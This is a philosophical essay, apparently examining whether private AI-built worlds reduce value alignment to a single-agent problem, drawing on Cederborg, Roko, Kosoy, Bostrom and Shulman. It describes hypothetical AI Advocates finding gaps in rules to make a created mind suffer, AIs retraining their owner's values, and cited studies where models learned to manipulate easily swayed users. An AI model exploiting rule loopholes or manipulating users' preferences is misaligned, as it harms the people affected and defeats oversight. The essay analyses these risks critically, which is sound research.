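A devout man, whom Cederborg also calls Bob, wishes nobody harm. But it matters to him that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics. Bob would prefer a world with no heretics and no suffering, but Steve is a heretic, so Bob's Advocate tries to punish Steve.

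The rules forbid torture, and any created mind must enthusiastically consent to its creation. The Advocate therefore designs OldSteve, a mind Steve could have become under certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents. Nobody tortures him, but his own mind makes him suffer terribly. Steve considers OldSteve a version of himself and is horrified. The Advocate can make many slightly varied copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a long time.

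A new rule could forbid this trick. Cederborg thought such patches would never be enough, because the Advocate is cleverer than the people who write the rules and can find gaps that no human would notice. Cederborg compared this to keeping an AI in a box, where if it is important that the AI stays inside, it is better not to build one that would try to get out.

Roko first answered that this would be a problem only if the Advocates were much more powerful than the AIs that police them. But Cederborg had already assumed perfect policing. Bob's Advocate breaks no rules, so the policing AIs have no grounds to stop it.

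Roko conceded that policing and people's wishes might be at odds, as they are today, but expected separation to reduce the need for police. Most conflicts are between people who live close together, and hardly anyone pursues a vendetta across continents. Roko thought police could cope with such vendettas if whole departments worked on nothing else and could read minds. This comparison is less reassuring when a tireless Advocate acts on Bob's principles for him, even if Bob might never bother to go after Steve himself.

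Roko suggested that AIs could negotiate the baseline rules. Cederborg replied that the result would depend on what happens if the negotiations fail. In one earlier proposal, a randomly chosen person would then decide everything. According to Cederborg, this fallback favours people who want to hurt others, and nobody noticed this for a long time. Other people would presumably concede a lot to avoid the chance that such a person is chosen.

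### Hiding Steve

Roko then proposed a "cosmic block", which would let people stop other worlds from knowing about them, except through a few agreed tests, such as one for torture. If Steve used it, Bob's Advocate wouldn't know he existed and so could hardly want to punish him.

Cederborg answered that a torture test wouldn't detect what happens to OldSteve, because nobody is torturing him. The block would also keep Steve from finding out, so he couldn't object.

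If Bob already knows Steve, the block would have to erase some of Bob's memories. Cederborg thought the damage would spread widely, because people remember each other partly through conversations about other people. Two friends who once nearly fell out over Steve might no longer know why they had become distant. Their Advocates would then have to use damaged memories to work out what the friends truly wanted. A clever Advocate might discover Steve anyway, from the traces he left on his family, friends and workplaces.

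Roko also objected that Bob's Advocate might create OldEve, whose personality is close to Steve's, because someone can want to hurt people like Steve without knowing him. The block might then keep Steve from learning that someone hates him, but OldEve would suffer just as much as OldSteve.

### Paying to cancel a computation

Roko also proposed a kind of simulated war. If one person spends resources on a computation, anybody else can cancel it by giving up the same amount, and the system destroys both amounts. People who hate something in another world could then stop it without attacking ELYSIUM itself. Since both sides lose resources, they would have a strong reason to negotiate first.

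Cederborg used simple arithmetic to show how dangerous this could be. Suppose everyone has one equal share, and ten people who only want to live long, simple lives need a tenth of a share each. They dislike nine others, whose worlds use nine shares in total. If each of the ten gives up the nine-tenths of a share they don't need, they can cancel everything in the nine worlds and kill their owners.

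They could also threaten people one at a time and demand that each change how they live. The threats would be credible because carrying them out would take almost no resources. On a larger scale, a 55% majority could use up 45 percentage points of its holdings to wipe out the other 45%. This would destroy nine-tenths of all resources, but a majority with modest needs might not mind.

Roko replied that a majority with such wishes would probably stop anyone from building ELYSIUM if its rules forbade acting on them. Roko also wanted to ban threats, as countries ban protection rackets, while still allowing protests that hurt both sides. But a ban on threats would not affect Cederborg's ten people, because they don't need to threaten anybody. They really would rather burn their spare resources than leave the nine alone.

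The underlying problem is that the price of cancelling a life depends on what it costs to run, not on how much it matters to the person living it. Raising the price helps only up to a point. If cancelling a computation cost a hundred times what it cost to run, 112 people with the same modest needs could still kill one person, and a man whom millions hate would be in serious danger. The few people who cared about the victims in a cruel owner's world, however, could no longer afford to stop him. A guaranteed minimum that nobody can cancel would protect Steve, but it would also protect Bob's Advocate while it ran OldSteve on Bob's guaranteed share. People would have to agree on which computations deserve protection, a decision the payments were supposed to make unnecessary.

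### A say in what AIs want for you

Cederborg instead proposed giving each person influence over which preferences about them an AI may adopt. Steve wouldn't have to rely on rules about what Bob's Advocate does, because he would have a say in whether it wants to punish him. Cederborg argued that this avoids the contradictions that could arise if Ann and Ben each controlled everything they cared about and their powers overlapped. Each can have influence over the preferences that concern them. The proposal doesn't guarantee that people would get what they wanted.

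Cederborg's restriction seems a better protection than a list of prohibited acts, because an AI that doesn't want to hurt Steve has no reason to search for gaps in the rules. The restriction would apply to what the AI itself wants, unlike Kosoy's denosing, which ignores Ann's preferences about Ben for one round of bargaining.

Roko objected that influence over the preferences of a single entity would cause much more conflict than control over separate places. This seems right for preferences that involve two people. If Ann wants her AI to help her win back Ben's friendship, and Ben wants no AI to pursue this, they can't both get what they want. Giving Ben a veto would settle this, but with the same right Bob could veto the police AI's preference that he leave Steve alone, so somebody would have to decide which preferences are exempt.

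It is also hard to say which preferences are about Steve. Bob's Advocate could want to punish heretics in general without referring to any particular person. If Steve could object to that, presumably so could every other heretic, and Bob could object to any general preference that might be used against him. Cederborg's idea needs an account of when a general preference concerns someone enough to give them a say.

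The idea also weakens the reduction. If Steve helps to decide what goals Bob's Advocate may have, the Advocate no longer serves Bob alone. We could accept this for the sake of safety, but every individual AI would then do some of the combining of people's preferences.

### How much easier is the remaining problem?

Any shared world would also have to divide resources, forbid some acts, inspect people and change its rules, so private worlds don't add these tasks. They remove many others, such as getting Ann and Ben to agree about architecture, noise or what to plant in a valley. Computing power, like land, is also easy to divide.

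Prohibitions are harder to split. The base layer either lets Bob's Advocate create OldSteve or it doesn't, and people who disagree about this may be no closer to agreement than they would be in a shared world. A mistake could also be harder to escape. Someone who dislikes a country's laws can sometimes move elsewhere, but every private world depends on the same base layer, and owners who have forgotten that it exists can't complain about it.

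Separation also creates a danger. A single AI serving everyone would have to weigh Bob's wish to punish heretics against Steve's wish to be left alone. An Advocate that serves only Bob has no duty to consider Steve's wishes, so the base layer has to protect Steve from an intelligent opponent that is looking for ways to hurt him.

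## Does a private world contain only one agent?

The argument for the reduction assumes that a private world contains only one agent, its owner, so the AI serving that owner has nobody else's wishes to weigh. This assumption fails if the owner's companions have interests of their own, and it may also fail if the owner's own wishes conflict.

### Cleo's townspeople

Suppose Cleo's AI builds her a town with 1,000 inhabitants. If they experience nothing, Cleo is alone there, and the AI can arrange the town entirely to suit her. If they are conscious, the town contains 1,001 people and the AI serves only one of them. If every owner had such a town, a plan that gave each owner a perfect world would leave out about 99.9% of all people.

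Yampolskiy would fill the worlds with philosophical zombies or non-playing characters, which he treats as the same thing. But a non-playing character in a video game is a fairly simple program that does very little of what a human brain does. A zombie would have to do all of it without experiencing anything, and many philosophers doubt that this is possible.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a system can have experiences if it carries out the right sort of computation, whether in a brain or on a chip. On this view, a townsman whose mind worked exactly like a human's would be conscious, so the AI would have to produce his behaviour by some other process. That is easy for a shopkeeper who wishes Cleo good morning. A friend who has known her for thirty years, teases her about old mistakes and changes his mind after an argument might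 need something much more like a human mind, and nobody knows at what point such a character would become conscious.

Bostrom and Shulman also consider acting. One contented digital mind could play all 1,000 townspeople, just as a human actor can play a grieving widow without feeling grief. Cleo would then have one real companion, who might enjoy the job. But a very good performance could require such a detailed inner model of the widow that the model itself suffers, even though the actor feels fine. Bostrom and Shulman call the abuse of minds inside another mind "mind crime".

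### Who counts as a party?

Kosoy allows created minds to be conscious, but only people alive when the AI starts would take part in the bargaining. This fixes the number of people whose preferences the AI has to combine, but everyone else still has interests. For example, a townsman who hates living under Cleo doesn't hate it any less because he is excluded from the bargaining.

Kosoy gave only practical reasons for this limit, and they don't imply that later minds matter less. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. If we accept this, we have to count the townspeople, and premise four fails in Cleo's town.

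The townspeople might still have some protection. Kosoy's denosing operator removes each party's preferences about what other parties experience, and created minds are not parties. So if Ann wants Cleo's townspeople not to suffer, her wish would seem to keep its weight even in the first round of bargaining. But their protection would depend on Ann's goodwill and on how much she would give up for them.

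### Minds that agree to everything

Roko expected created minds to limit what owners could have, because most people with enough resources would want a world full of other people with themselves at the top, which leaves somebody else at the bottom. Roko's example is a man who lives in a volcano lair with a harem whose members have no other purpose. They agree to this, although it isn't the best world for them, and Roko called it a form of "consensual harm". Roko saw no neat boundary between acceptable and unacceptable cases, and thought the nearest thing to one was informed consent, perhaps backed by tests of how much of a mind's existence is miserable. It might be acceptable for a companion to feel a little sad for a moment, but regular beatings would matter.

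Consent is normally informative because people have wishes before anyone makes them an offer. If Ben agrees to work in Cleo's town, he has presumably compared the job with his alternatives. But if Cleo's AI designs a townsman to want whatever Cleo needs from him, his agreement shows only that the AI designed him successfully.

Designing such minds might be easy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a digital mind could have a wish that is trivial to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. Cleo's AI could create 1,000 people whose strongest wish is for Cleo to be mayor. Everyone could then get their favourite outcome, and the AI would have no conflicting preferences to aggregate, even with 1,001 agents in the town.

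Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar moral question about designing digital minds to support certain privileges for humans. Parents try to pass on their values, but many of us would object if they fixed a child's loyalties by editing genes. They see two differences between editing a child's genes and designing a digital mind. A child has a default nature that parents can leave alone, whereas a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have suppressed desires that conflict with the implanted ones, while a programmer could perhaps build a digital mind without this conflict.

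These are good reasons to allow modest design, such as creating townspeople who like living in towns. I find them less convincing as reasons to create people who exist to adore Cleo, because a programmer who has to choose some preferences can still choose bad ones.

In their 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect even a mind as capable as an adult human, especially if someone engineered the consent. One unusually compliant mind could copy itself many times and become an exploited underclass. They also advise against making minds that will probably have miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

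This advice would cover OldSteve, the mind that Bob's Advocate designs to agree to its creation and then suffer. Roko had suggested instead that OldSteve get the same education and choice as children in the blogger Scott Alexander's essay about an archipelago of separate communities, where every child learns about the other communities and how to leave. Cederborg replied that OldSteve would presumably turn down the chance to leave because he thinks he has a duty to exist, not because he lacks information. A limit on misery would still protect him if he stayed.

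One option is to ban created minds. Roko objected that a ban would deprive the companions in the volcano lair of a good existence, but if nobody creates them, nobody exists to miss it. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Many people who like the slogan still think it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable, so a limit on misery should be easier to agree on than a ban.

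To enforce the limit, somebody would have to look inside the worlds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that has full access to a private computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then deletes its memories of the visit. Anyone could check the inspector's source code. Such an inspector seems much better for Cleo's privacy than a recording of her life, but the owners would all need to define the crime in the same way.

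### A daughter called Dora

Suppose Ann and Ben share a universe and have a daughter, Dora. Nobody designed her wishes, and she hasn't agreed to anything. Her parents' quiet valley may suit her at five, but at twenty she may want a city. The AI then has to combine three people's preferences if she stays, or somebody has to supply another world if she gets her own.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would then probably ration permits, or require would-be parents to deposit enough money to meet the child's needs. If Ann and Ben had 60 units of computing power each and gave Dora an equal share, all three would have 40 units. Other owners would lose nothing, but Ann and Ben might no longer have enough for the world they wanted.

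Dora also creates a problem for owners who have forgotten that anything exists outside their world. Under Alexander's rule, somebody would have to teach her about the other worlds, and she might well tell her parents about them.

*everything is okay*, an online utopia run by an AI called Elua, avoids adding people who haven't consented. In a discussion of it, its author suggested that would-be parents could merge versions of their minds. The merged mind would state its preferences in advance, then change itself until it was reasonably childlike. Alternatively, an unconscious stand-in could occupy the child's body until a certain age, when the merged mind would replace it. The author accepted that Elua would prevent people from starting a family if no such substitute satisfied them. Even here, then, some owners have to give up something they badly want for somebody who doesn't exist yet. It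 is also unclear whether a mind can consent for the child it will become if the child keeps very few of its memories and desires.

### A hundred Anns

Owners who exist as software could copy themselves. Suppose there are 100 owners with one unit of computing power each. One of them, Ann, makes 99 copies of herself, and each copy counts as a new owner with an equal share. There are now 199 owners with about half a unit each, and Ann and her copies together hold just over half of the computing power. Any owner who wants more influence has a reason to do the same.

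Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their own voting power with the copies. If the base layer treated computing power the same way, each Ann would get a hundredth of a unit and the other owners would lose nothing. This seems fair when every copy remembers deciding to make copies, but less fair to Ann at 20, restored by the AI from an old scan, who remembers no such decision. A hundredth of a unit may also be too little for a decent life, and the other owners would then have to either help the copies or let them suffer for the original's choice.

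Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. But even if all hundred Anns are one person, they can still conflict, because they have identical tastes and all want the same house by the lake.

Ease of copying also appears in Shulman and Bostrom's list of reasons digital minds might get far more well-being from resources than humans do. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the list mixes up one being with an enormous claim and many beings with ordinary claims. The objection seems right, and it makes Cleo's townspeople harder to dismiss. We might refuse to give everything to a single creature that enjoys it a million times more than we do, but the townspeople are many beings who each have an ordinary claim.

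Treating the inhabitants of Cleo's private world decently might not take many resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy to keep one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. If Cleo mainly wants a beautiful town, she can probably share it with them, but extra energy won't help if she wants to rule people who would rather rule themselves.

### One person with three criteria

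Now suppose that the companions really are unconscious and that Ann has no children or copies. Her AI has only Ann to please, but it might still have several rankings to combine. Suppose she judges the three uses of her valley by three criteria, listed here from best to worst:

- Beauty: forest, farm, town
- Food: farm, town, forest
- Things to do: town, forest, farm

The forest beats the farm on two of the three criteria, the farm beats the town on two, and the town beats the forest on two. If Ann always picks the option that wins on more criteria, her choices form the same cycle as the three friends' votes.

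The mathematician Kenneth May looked for circles like this in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe the experiment. May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
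| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Candidate A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. None had the reverse cycle of preferences. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

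Many of these students were probably counting criteria, as May thought, because all 17 circles went the same way. Careless answers alone could have produced this many circles. With three pairs there are eight possible sets of answers, two of them circular, so students who tossed coins would have produced about 15 circles. But those circles would have gone in both directions, and the chance that 17 random circles would all go the same way is 1 in 65,536.

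It is less clear how common such circles are. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) criticise studies, including May's, that count circles across many people who each answer once. Such counts can mislead because reversing a single choice in a ranking of 102 options can create one circle or 100, depending on the choice. They re-examined data from more than 20 studies and found that many of the results fitted people who have a consistent ranking at any one moment but sometimes change it. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He (2021) asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, a question close to May's, and the participants rarely went in circles.

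Ann would also have better ways out of a circle than a group does. Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that people can trade one criterion off against another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice the circle, which her AI could point out. She could say how much beauty matters to her compared with food without making the comparisons between people that Arrow thought made no sense. She could also let one criterion decide everything, as those 21 students apparently did with intelligence. A dictator is bad for a group because other people lose out, but criteria aren't people and can't be wronged.

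Simple counting sometimes works too. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) takes Black's result about voters whose preferences fit a single line and applies it to performance measures that each rank a set of AI models. Ann's criteria might also fit a line, though the three above don't.

Other circles come from shortcuts. Suppose Ann prefers quieter valleys, but when two valleys differ by less than 3 decibels, she picks the more beautiful one. Valley X has a noise level of 34 decibels and a beauty score of 7, Y has 32 and 3, and Z has 30 and 0. She picks X over Y and Y over Z for their beauty, but Z over X because it is 4 decibels quieter. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky found circles of this kind in people he had selected because they seemed to use such a rule. Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend these rules as reasonable ways to save effort. Ann's AI could do the extra work for her, so she would need such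 rules less.

It would be harder to remove a circle that comes from regret. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example about shares:

- You make $800 because you bought some shares yesterday and the price has just gone up.
- You make $900 on shares that you had almost forgotten about.
- You make $1,000 on shares that you kept, but you sold just as many the day before the price went up.

You might prefer the first to the second because you feel clever, and the second to the third because you feel no regret. But you might prefer the third to the first, because $200 is enough to make up for the regret. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that some circular preferences are rational. If Ann's preferences are circular like this, her AI can't find her favourite world by learning her ranking, because she has no ranking.

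### Ann at 30 and Ann at 60

Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who meets his adviser three times a week. She always chooses the meeting place nearest to her classroom, which is in a different building each day. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over the term she prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The student doubts her rationality until she explains how she chooses.

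Her rankings on the three days follow the same pattern as the three friends' rankings of the valley. Her problem is easy to solve because she can go somewhere different each day, just as a private world could be a forest on Monday and a town on Friday. If she had to pick one meeting place for the whole term, she would have to weigh her Monday preferences against her Friday ones.

Some choices in a private world are like that. Suppose Ann is 30 and wants to spend her life making something by hand. She has time to plant a wilderness or build a city, but not both. She now gives the wilderness 10 points and the city 2. Her AI predicts that by 60 she will be more sociable and will give the wilderness 3 and the city 9.

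The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person in this position should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If both Anns count equally, the wilderness wins by 13 points to 11. If the older Ann counts double, the city wins by 20 to 16. To add the scores, somebody has to decide that a point at 30 means as much as a point at 60. Ann's AI faces the same kind of question as an AI that serves two people, even though it serves only her.

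### When the world shapes its owner

So far Ann has changed by herself. But her AI arranges nearly everything she sees, so it can hardly avoid influencing what she comes to want. Yampolskiy assumes that a well-aligned AI would not "directly hack" its owner to get better feedback. That assumption rules out tampering with Ann's brain but leaves open how much ordinary influence is acceptable.

Suppose Ann would rate each of the next 50 years in her valley 6 out of 10. Her AI could instead spend a year teaching her to love a bare grey room. She would rate that year 2 and each of the next 49 years 10. If the AI judges each year by the values Ann has in that year, the valley scores 300 and the room scores 492, so it should retrain her. If it judges every year by her present values, under which a year in the room rates 1, the room scores only 50, so it should leave her alone.

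Most of us would want the second answer. But an AI that always used Ann's present values might also stop her from outgrowing a prejudice, or from learning to love music she now finds unbearable. Allowing only the changes she approves of afterwards wouldn't protect her from the grey room, because the AI would have taught her to approve. Her approval would count for no more than the loyalty of the townsman Cleo's AI designed.

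In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues showed that standard methods, which treat people's preferences as fixed, can reward an AI for changing those preferences. They also compared eight possible definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Each definition either made the AI too cautious or could lead it to influence people in undesirable ways.

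Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. The AI in a private world would have its single user's lifetime to learn which tactics work on that person.

Perhaps the AI should follow Ann's extrapolated volition. A fully informed Ann might see what is wrong with the grey room and also what is good about the music. Yampolskiy cites a 1994 paper by the philosopher David Sobel as evidence that different people's moral preferences probably can't be merged without a sacrifice. But Sobel's paper is about one person's well-being, so it is just as much a problem for the single-person extrapolation that Yampolskiy keeps.

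Sobel asked how anyone could be fully informed about all the lives open to them. Ann would have to know what each life is like from the inside. If she tried them one after another, each would change how she saw the next. For example, years in either a monastery or the city might make the other seem shallow or empty. The order could therefore decide what she wanted in the end, just as the order of the votes decided what the AI built in the shared valley. Somebody would have to choose an order, or combine the judgments of differently informed versions of Ann.

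The AI could wipe Ann's memory after each life and return all the memories at the end. But it is unclear whether anyone could hold so many conflicting outlooks in mind at once, or why Ann should accept the judgement of a person so unlike her. Sobel also worried that a fully informed self might see our ordinary lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

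These objections apply most strongly to full information. An AI could extrapolate only a little, for example by telling Ann that the diamond is in the other box. Every informed version of her would probably agree about that, but they are less likely to agree about whether she should become a monk.

### Is conflict within one person milder?

A defender of private worlds can reply that all this is much less serious than conflict between people. If Ann puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, she gets the benefit herself, but if she suffers so that Ben can avoid a toothache, nothing makes up for her loss. The philosopher John Rawls criticised utilitarianism on these grounds in 1971, arguing that it takes a way of choosing that makes sense for one person and applies it to a whole society.

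The reply works well for Ann's three criteria. If she chooses the forest, she eats worse but has a more beautiful view, and she is the one who gets both. The reply also works for most changes over a few years, since she will usually remember what she gave up and care about why. Even if she chooses badly, nobody else had a better claim to make the choice.

This reply works less well as the two Anns become more different. If Ann at 30 builds the city for her older self, she spends decades on something she doesn't want, and by the time she enjoys the city, the Ann who disliked it is gone. Erasing her memory makes this worse, because an older Ann who can't remember the sacrifice can hardly feel that it was worth it. The reply doesn't help Dora or the townspeople, because their losses and Cleo's or Ann's gains fall in different lives. It also doesn't help a copy who has to live on a hundredth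 of a unit so that another Ann can have the house by the lake.

In the 2021 discussion of private utopias, one participant imagined somebody who has finished with life and thinks an enemy deserves to suffer. This person might be happy to wake up tomorrow as a suffering version of the enemy, or to make ten billion copies of themselves that all later become suffering versions of the enemy. Formally, the world has only one owner, who has agreed to everything, but the minds that wake up would have the enemy's wishes and would want the suffering to stop.

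## Which goods cannot be had alone?

The case for private worlds also assumes that each world can contain everything its owner values. Cleo's wish to live among real people is a counterexample, and not a small exception, because much of what people care about depends on other people. An AI can replace those people much more easily for some of these goods than for others.

### Street lights, languages and parties

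Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can keep other people from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts rice, which Bob can't eat if Sally does, with a Bruckner symphony, which she can enjoy without taking anything away from his enjoyment. If Bob pays for a street light, he can't stop Sally from benefiting from it. Communities often end up with too few street lights because people can benefit without paying, so everyone hopes somebody else will pay.

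Private worlds mostly solve this problem. Ann's AI can light her streets and clean her air without anyone else's help. Marmor (2001) observes in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* that clean air takes collective effort only where there is pollution. In a remote enough place, people can just breathe it. The exceptions are goods that owners share wherever they live. One is the security of the base layer, because protecting it for Ann also protects it for Ben. Another is Forethought's example of flourishing civilisations, which everybody values a little.

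Conventions are useful because other people follow them. It hardly matters which side of the road we drive on, as long as we all pick the same one. Marmor notes that common knowledge of what everyone can do is usually enough in such cases, whereas people need penalties when each would gain by cheating. In her own world, Ann can drive on either side, and her characters can speak any language she likes.

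A thousand people who share a language form 499,500 pairs who can understand each other. If each person drifted into a private language, no pair could, and people would notice the loss when they wanted to talk to somebody else. An AI interpreter could restore most of this understanding, though probably less of it for jokes and poems, so conventions like language seem a fairly minor obstacle to reducing value alignment to a single-agent problem.

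Participatory goods are harder to replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* explains that, for the legal philosopher Denise Réaume, one person can enjoy a participatory good only if others enjoy it too. Clean air is just as good for Ann if nobody else breathes it, but she can't have a convivial party by herself. Goemans, in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, credits Réaume with the term. The philosophers Jeremy Waldron and Joseph Raz called the same kind of good "communal" and "shared", respectively.

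*Rights and Participatory Goods* (Morauta 2005) defines a participatory good slightly differently, as one that consists in an activity that needs more than one participant. A friendship partly consists in what the friends do together, whereas a well is the product of digging and is still there when the digging stops.

Deneulin and Townsend, in *Public goods, global public goods and the common good*, imagine a village where women used to walk a long way for water. After the village gets a well, they still sometimes make the walk because they like being together. Ann's AI could bring water to her door, and it could also build the path and three companions to talk with her. On Réaume's definition, walking with them wouldn't be the same good if the companions enjoyed nothing.

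A party is a more convincing example of a participatory good than a team game, because part of the pleasure is that the other guests are having fun. Philosophers often list team games too, but plenty of people enjoy playing football on a computer with ten simulated teammates.

Deneulin and Townsend also point out that too many users can spoil a public good such as a beach, whereas a participatory good suffers when people withdraw. Everyone who leaves for a private world therefore takes something away from the people who used to walk, play or talk with them.

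Charles Taylor argued that some goods depend on other people even more deeply. He called them irreducibly social, meaning we can't break them down into separate goods for individuals. One of his examples is a culture in which people can recognise an act as heroic.

### Friends, admirers and rivals

A party can be good with almost any guests, but other goods depend on a particular relationship. Ann values her friendship with Cleo partly because of what they have been through together, so a stranger with the same sense of humour could not replace Cleo.

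Recognition is another relational good. Suppose Ann writes a novel and thinks there is an even chance that it is good. If honest readers praise 80% of good novels and 20% of bad ones, one honest reader's praise should make her 80% confident that hers is good. Readers designed to please her would praise it either way, so their praise should leave her at 50%. Her AI could build an accurate critic that experiences nothing, and Ann would learn as much about her novel from it as from an honest reader, but the book still wouldn't have moved anybody.

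Comparative goods depend on how a person compares with others. For example, only one of a million owners can be the best chess player among them. Their AIs could make each of them the champion of a private world, and many might be happy with that, as Kosoy suggested about leading roles. But if two owners both want to be the best among real players, their AIs can't satisfy both at once.

Equality is comparative too, although everyone can have it at the same time. The base layer could give Ann and Ben equal shares of computing power even if they never met. But if Ann wants to live among people who treat one another as equals, she needs real people who could look down on her and don't.

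The table shows the results of three tests on an example of each good. In the last column, choosing companions differs from designing them because a chosen friend can still refuse.

| Good | Can a private world supply the experience? | Does the good need real other people? | Does it need people the owner did not choose or design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: street lighting | Yes, and the lighting too | No | No |
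| Conventional: a common language | Yes | Only for talking to real people | Only for talking to strangers |
| Participatory: a convivial party | Yes | Yes | No, because the owner can choose the guests |
| Irreducibly social: a culture that honours heroism | Yes | Yes, to keep it alive | Mostly, because people inherit it from strangers |
| Relational: friendship | Yes | Yes | No, but designing a friend may spoil it |
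| Relational: recognition for a novel | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the praise is to mean much |
| Comparative: being the best at chess | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the best rivals may be strangers |
| Comparative: equal standing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is to cover more than a circle of friends |

### Taylor's argument about culture

In his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods", Taylor attacked the view, common in economics, that what is good for a society is just the sum of what is good for its members. Rothfork's teaching notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, identify three assumptions behind that view: consequences decide what is right, only individuals are real, and every value belongs to some individual.

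Taylor thought this view worked for some public goods. A dam protects every household in a valley, but each household would be just as safe if it could protect itself. The households want the same thing, and buying it together is cheaper.

He thought culture was different. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some things that people do and experience are good in themselves, such as a selfless act of heroism or the appreciation of a great work of art.
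2. They can be good in this way only against a background of shared understanding. Without any idea of heroism, people might run into burning buildings, but nobody could admire it as heroic.
3. The culture that provides this background is not just a means to these goods. We can imagine safety without a dam, but not heroism without the ideas that make sense of it.
4. So anyone who values these things for themselves must also value the culture for itself.
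5. A culture does not belong to any one individual. Like a language, it exists in what people do and understand together.
6. So at least one thing is good in itself without being the good of any individual.

Taylor also argued from friendship. Two friends value the fact that they both see themselves as friends, so their friendship is good for "us", and this is part of what makes it good for each of them.

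The second and third steps of the argument about culture are convincing. Rothfork adds that we can't treat physics, music or sport as interchangeable routes to a reward we already understand, because people learn what these activities are worth by devoting years to them, and those years change the people.

The fourth step is weaker. Heroism needs culture, but we also can't imagine it without danger, and it doesn't follow that danger is good in itself. Taylor could reply that danger only provides the occasion for heroism, while culture shapes what we admire. He would still have to explain why whatever shapes an admirable thing must itself be good.

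An individualist can also reject the conclusion by arguing that whatever is good is good for some individual. Marmor makes this reply to Waldron, who described communal goods as valuable to the members of a group considered together. Conviviality is a property of the party, but it is good for the guests. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that an interest in a shared culture can simply be the interest of the several people who share it.

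The encyclopedia also gives a harder case for the individualist. A football club drops a member who is playing badly so that it can win. He would personally rather play, but as a member he shares the club's interest in winning. That shared interest seems to follow from the club's. The individualist can answer that winning matters only because players and supporters care about it. If they all stopped caring, it is hard to see who would be worse off when the club lost.

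Some philosophers, such as Miodrag Jovanović, would still disagree, because they hold that groups such as nations can have a value that doesn't depend on what they do for their members. On this view, if the last thousand speakers of a language each moved into a private world and were all better off there, something valuable might still have been lost. An individualist who accepts that everyone is better off would have nothing to regret, unless people outside the group also loved the language.

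We don't have to settle this to judge private worlds. They are supposed to supply everything that is good for their owners, so failing to supply something that is good for no owner wouldn't count against them. Owners would also bring their culture with them. If Ann grew up admiring heroes, she can still admire them in her forest, although a child who grew up there with only an AI would have whatever culture the AI provided. Participatory goods are a more direct problem, because an individualist can agree that they are good for Ann and must still admit that her AI can't supply them.

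### Why an AI cannot build half a conversation

Suppose the individualist is right that a conversation between Ann and Cleo is good only because it is good for each of them. Ann's AI still can't produce her benefit separately, because she can't have a conversation with Cleo unless Cleo is having one with her.

The model of separate worlds assumes that the AIs can build every combination of worlds. Suppose we label Ann's and Cleo's evenings "together" or "alone". This gives four combinations, with Ann's evening first: (together, together), (together, alone), (alone, together) and (alone, alone). The middle two are impossible. The assumption therefore fails even if Ann and Cleo each care only about their own evening and the AIs have unlimited computing power.

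If both women want to talk, there is nothing to aggregate, since (together, together) is best for both, but the two worlds have to meet somewhere. If Cleo would rather be alone, both possible outcomes are Pareto optimal, and somebody has to decide between them.

In ordinary life, we decide by letting Cleo refuse. Ann may lose less under this rule than it seems. Morauta discusses the view that the valuable kind of friendship exists only if both people take part voluntarily. If so, forcing Cleo to come would give Ann the outward form of an evening with a friend but not what she wanted, and no amount of computing power would give her a willing Cleo.

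Raz held that a right exists only where somebody's interests are strong enough to put other people under a duty, so Ann could have a right to company only if her interest in it were that strong. When a group has a right to a shared good, no single member's interest is strong enough by itself. Marmor adds that a right to a common good would usually require other people to share one's values, and calls this kind of duty "morally very disturbing".

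Morauta is less strict, and thinks that whether others have a duty to provide such a good depends on how much a person needs it and how much the duty would burden them. But even Morauta doubts that anyone has a duty to chat with someone just so that person can speak their native language. So although the base layer could guarantee Ann a fair share of energy, it could hardly guarantee that she has friends.

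Her AI might try to get around Cleo's refusal. It could change what Cleo wants, which would violate Cleo's wishes. Or it could build a companion who resembles Cleo, though a good enough copy might be conscious and have wishes of its own.

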